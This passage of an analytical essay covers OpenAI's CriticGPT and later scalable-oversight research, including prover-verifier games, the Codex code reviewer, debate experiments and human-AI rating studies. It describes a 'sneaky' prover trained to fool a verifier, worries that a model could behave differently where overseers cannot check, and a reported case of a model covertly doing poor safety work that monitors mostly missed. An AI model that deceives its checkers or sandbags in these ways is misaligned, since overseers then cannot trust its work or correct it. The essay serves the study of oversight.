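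The acknowledgements show that the project kept some support inside OpenAI. The authors thank Barret Zoph, who led the work on training ChatGPT after its initial pretraining, for help "at the end of the project", and OpenAI's blog post credits Greg Brockman, the company's president. Someone with authority evidently wanted the work finished and published, but finishing a nearly complete project takes far fewer resources than starting a new one, so this is weak evidence about the company's priorities after May.

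The paper is also weak evidence on whether OpenAI had starved the team of computing power, as Fortune reported in May. The limits it describes on training, data and experiments are consistent with a shortage, but any research group would face some of them, since few could repeat the full training of a commercial chatbot for each experiment. The authors also thank OpenAI's platform team for "great GPU infrastructure".

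OpenAI's next safety paper, in July, also came from the superalignment team. It described an experiment in training models to write solutions that a weaker model can check, and Leike's talk presented it alongside CriticGPT as work done during his time at the company. OpenAI published three pieces of research that the team had begun before it broke up, all within about six weeks, so the company did not bury the team's results. New projects begun after May would have been better evidence of its commitment, as would the use of critics in training ChatGPT, which OpenAI had said in June it was only beginning to work on.

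## July 2024 to December 2026: whether AI critics keep human feedback reliable

CriticGPT relied on the idea that checking a reported bug takes less skill than finding it. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk to other researchers, Leike (2023) argued that in most fields judging work is easier than producing it. People can see who won a match they could not have played in and choose between phones they could not build. Cryptography has exceptions, since encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption.

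McAleese and colleagues argued at the end of their paper that critics should also improve along with the models they check. Relying on human ratings without such help looked unpromising. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike described experiments in which larger reward models trained on small models' labels barely outperformed those small models. He took this as some evidence that ordinary RLHF will stop working once models are smarter than their raters, though people may differ from small models in ways that matter.

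In an online exchange with critics of OpenAI's plan, Leike distinguished two versions of the claim that evaluation is easier than generation. The strong version is that people without help can tell good alignment research from bad, or at least never accept bad work, in which case RLHF would be enough without AI critics. Leike thought this was unlikely. The weak version is that people with AI help are better at judging research than at producing it. Leike was fairly optimistic that this would be enough, even for superhuman research. Leike also thought that rejecting a good proposal mattered much less than accepting a bad one, because more computing power can produce more proposals.

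Even the weak version requires people to judge the critic's claims. If a critique says that a program fails when two requests arrive at once, someone has to understand how the program handles simultaneous requests or run a test that shows the failure. A complicated test may have its own bugs, and the person may need another assistant to check it. Leike called knowing when to trust the assistant a core open problem, and worried that a model might learn to recognise tasks its overseers could not check and behave differently on them.

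Maja Trębacz, who devised CriticGPT's search procedure, later ran into this difficulty while working on a code reviewer for OpenAI. In the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz said that the very experienced engineers OpenAI hired to assess the reviewer's comments still found it very hard to tell whether a comment was correct when the code was not theirs. Several times Trębacz dismissed a comment on Trębacz's own code and discovered only after an hour's work that it was right, so a rater who didn't spend that hour would have rejected a correct comment.

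### Training against a checker

McAleese and colleagues never trained a model on critic-assisted ratings to see whether it wrote better code. In a second experiment, published in July 2024, the superalignment team did train models against a checker, but the checker was another model and the tasks were school maths problems. The team wanted a large model to write solutions that people could follow, and reported the work in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024, with McAleese and Leike among the co-authors).

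The researchers trained a small model, the verifier, to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. An automatic grader determined which were correct. They then told a larger model, the prover, to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". The helpful prover was rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and the sneaky prover for incorrect ones that it accepted. The researchers then trained a new verifier on the provers' latest solutions and repeated the process.

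Over the rounds, the verifiers became harder to fool, and people who had 45 seconds per solution got better at judging the helpful prover's work. When the researchers rewarded only correct answers, the model became very accurate, but its solutions became largely unintelligible and people got worse at judging them. The readable model solved fewer problems than the one trained only to be correct.

This is a reason not to infer too much from CriticGPT's results. Training can change how easy a model's answers are to check, and OpenAI tested CriticGPT only on answers from a model that had not trained against it. The sneaky prover might also help make better critics, since McAleese and colleagues had suggested training models to plant bugs more realistic than the ones their contractors inserted.

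The method also depended on the difference in size between the two models. When the verifier had one ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, training became unstable. When the two had equal computing power, the verifier did not become more robust from round to round. According to *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), Engels and colleagues focused in 2025 on how the probability of successful oversight depends on how much more capable the model is than its overseer.

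Leike thought the team had made an obvious mistake by using the prover's working as the solution that the verifier checked. The model could instead think first and then write a separate, readable solution. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3, which McAleese later worked on, separate their reasoning from the final answer. Reinforcement learning for such models also needs fewer human ratings when a program can check the result.

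### From short programs to whole code bases

The programs in CriticGPT's tests were typically short, and the critic could not open other files. McAleese and colleagues did not investigate bugs spread across many lines. Suppose a programmer renames a setting in one file while another file still uses the old name. Nothing in the changed lines is wrong by itself, so a critic given only those lines is unlikely to find the bug.

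OpenAI addressed this with a reviewer for Codex, its coding agent. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) wrote that CriticGPT had shaped their methods but "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". The new reviewer can reason before it comments, search the whole code base and run code. When the researchers gave GPT-5 this access, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than when it saw only the proposed change. Training it specifically for code review improved the results further. The researchers did not report separately how well it finds bugs spread over several files.

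McAleese and colleagues had also warned that CriticGPT still invented bugs at quite a high rate. The Codex team decided to accept a reviewer that misses somewhat more bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. They want each comment to have a high value of

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

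In an invented example, a correct comment saves a developer 60 minutes, checking any comment takes 10, and a false alarm does another 15 minutes' worth of harm through lost time and trust. If a comment has probability p of being correct, its value in minutes is 60p − 10 − 15(1 − p), or 75p − 25, so it is worth making only if p is above one third.

By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside OpenAI, as well as every change inside the company. It commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex. Authors changed the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on changes written by people. More than 80% of users' reactions to comments were positive.

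These figures show that developers found many comments worth acting on, but not how many bugs the reviewer missed. Developers may also change code that was fine or ignore a comment that was right. The gap between 46% and 53% could mean that the reviewer is less reliable on Codex's code, or that people take less care over code they did not write. Trębacz and colleagues considered the reviewer similarly effective on both kinds of code. But in a test on known bugs, it found more in human-written code, and cutting its thinking time reduced its performance more on Codex's code.

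Testing whether a critic misses errors requires material whose errors are already known. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) collects long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban, in which experts marked the specific mistakes. On some of these tasks, experts outperformed the best models of early 2025. Those models are now old, but researchers can still use the data to check whether a critic found the actual mistake or rejected a bad answer for the wrong reason.

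Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance "a serious risk", because teams may treat a review with no complaints as a guarantee that the code is safe. In the talk, Trębacz said that OpenAI had already begun to see people rely on the reviewer in this way, though this was not yet a prominent problem. The company watches for over-reliance by tracking how many bugs get past review, and reports that fewer changes now need a later fix.

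The reviewer and the code generator also share the same underlying model, so the generator might learn to write code that the reviewer approves. Trębacz and colleagues had no clean way to measure this, and relied on comparisons such as the one between code written by Codex and code written by people. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its monitors had mostly failed to notice when one of its models covertly did poor work on safety research.

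OpenAI meant CriticGPT for raters, whereas the Codex reviewer helps developers decide what to do with finished code. Trębacz and colleagues say that OpenAI relies on automated checks when training models to write code, and that some over-sensitivity is acceptable in these checks. Under the formula, if checking a comment takes no time and a false alarm wastes one minute, a comment that might save 60 minutes is worth making even with only a 2% chance of being right. Leike also thought false alarms did little harm.

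OpenAI has not entirely given up the older idea. Trębacz said that developers' reactions could provide extra training signals for recursive reward modelling. But reacting to a comment is different from rating two answers. Good results with the reviewer do not show that critic-assisted ratings would train a better model.

### More than one round of critique

CriticGPT wrote its critique once and could not answer questions about it. McAleese and colleagues thought this might be much weaker than a longer exchange, such as a debate. The month after their paper, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested several kinds of exchange at Google DeepMind, using weaker models in place of human judges. In a debate, two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro argued for opposite answers. In "consultancy", a single copy argued for one answer while the judge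 asked it questions.

Debate led to more accurate judgments than consultancy on every type of task when the researchers randomly assigned the consultant a right or wrong answer. Judges were also more accurate with debate than with no help when the debaters could read an article that the judges could not see. On other tasks, including mathematics and coding, debate had little or no advantage over no help.

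The researchers also let the consultant choose which answer to defend. The judge was then as easily convinced when the consultant chose the wrong answer as when it chose the right one. When an opponent argued back, the judge was much better at rejecting wrong choices and slightly worse at accepting right ones. Like the consultant, a lone critic has no opponent, so nobody disputes its claims unless the person reading them does.

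Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the experiment avoided the real problem because Gemini 1.5 Pro was not trying to deceive anyone. He argued that a weaker judge would therefore do best to trust it, a strategy that would fail catastrophically when people most needed the judge. One of the researchers replied that debate should in theory let a judge do better than simple trust even when the stronger model is not deceptive. The researcher also acknowledged that the results were mixed and that the team had not trained any debaters, because it wanted to find a good setup before spending resources on training. The models are now more than two years old, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems, but Mowshowitz's objection applies to any test in which deferring to the AI is a good strategy.

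Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) reasoned in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* that if judging an answer is easier than writing one, judging a critique may be easier still. They recruited 32 graduates to take multiple-choice tests. At the first stage, people answered the question themselves. At the second, they compared two earlier answers, with the working shown, and gave their own answer. At the third, they also saw two of these comparisons. Accuracy rose from 66% to 83% to 91% on one set of school maths questions, and was highest at the third stage on all five kinds of question.

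When the earlier answers came from an AI that was better than the participants, the gains were smaller and less regular. On harder maths questions, people scored 44% alone and the larger of two Qwen models scored 63%. People who compared two of the model's answers scored 69%, and those who also read its critiques scored 70%. After a further round, they scored 66%. On an English test, the same people did slightly worse than the model at one stage. The tests were small, so a five-point lead is only three or four questions.

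AI models did not get the same benefit from critiquing each other's work. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model mostly repeated what it had read. Its verdict was correct 98% of the time after it read two correct answers, but only 1% of the time after it read two wrong ones. Newer models may do better, but chaining critics that behave this way increases agreement without adding much checking.

### What people do with the help

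AI assistance can keep human feedback reliable only if people can use it without accepting the AI's mistakes. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind warned that raters who receive a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant, in which case the human check would add nothing.

Whether people rely too much on an AI assistant seems to depend on what it shows them. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) gave raters an assistant for checking facts in AI output. It improved their accuracy, but they relied on it too much when it displayed its verdict, confidence and explanation. They trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. CriticGPT's critiques had some of both, since they quoted the code and gave a verdict on it.

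Looking for evidence does not always help people judge a model's answers. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues told participants that a model was right most of the time but not always. In one study, people researched GPT-4's answers online and became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong. In another, people who first read arguments for both possible answers did better on questions the model had got wrong, but not overall.

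Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people working with a model had outperformed both the model and people working alone. They concluded that the participants had probably benefited from knowing things the model did not. People could answer what they knew and defer to the model on the rest, without being able to tell a good argument from a bad one, but that advantage shrinks as models learn more.

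Two studies from 2026 look separately at the questions an AI gets right and those it gets wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) took the questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident and showed people its two most likely answers, with explanations. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's own 37.7%. Most of the gain came from people adopting correct suggestions. On questions the model got wrong, human accuracy improved so little that the change could have been due to chance.

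In October, Shi, Christ and colleagues ran a larger comparison for *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), with 416 raters and 3,957 questions on tasks such as spotting deception and unsafe actions by AI agents. The majority answer of three unaided raters was about as accurate as Anthropic's Sonnet model, but the raters made different mistakes. They were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of the questions, so people had many errors to correct. Some of the other raters saw three possible answers from Sonnet, and others worked through the task in parts that Google's Gemini had set out and mostly filled in.

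| Help for the raters | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 36.7% (Sonnet), 36.2% (Gemini) |
| Three possible answers from Sonnet | 61.7% | 20.6% |
| Task divided into parts by Gemini | 64.5% | 21.8% |

With Gemini's help, raters were more accurate overall but corrected far fewer of the AI's errors. Correcting those errors was the purpose of the human check, so an average score would have hidden the drop. On detailed plans for unsafe actions, accuracy fell from 89.7% without help to 81.2% with Sonnet's help and 84.9% with Gemini's. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another answer on the list was right, raters seldom picked the right one, and on one test of deception they picked it only 11% of the time, even though the list was in random order.

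Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison of conditions does not establish that the help caused the difference. Neither they nor Xu and colleagues tested a trained critic. Their assistants proposed answers, which are easy to copy, whereas CriticGPT looked for faults in an answer it had not written. A critic at least prompts people to doubt the answer. But people may stop looking for faults if the critic finds none, and they may believe problems it invents, as CriticGPT's contractors sometimes did.
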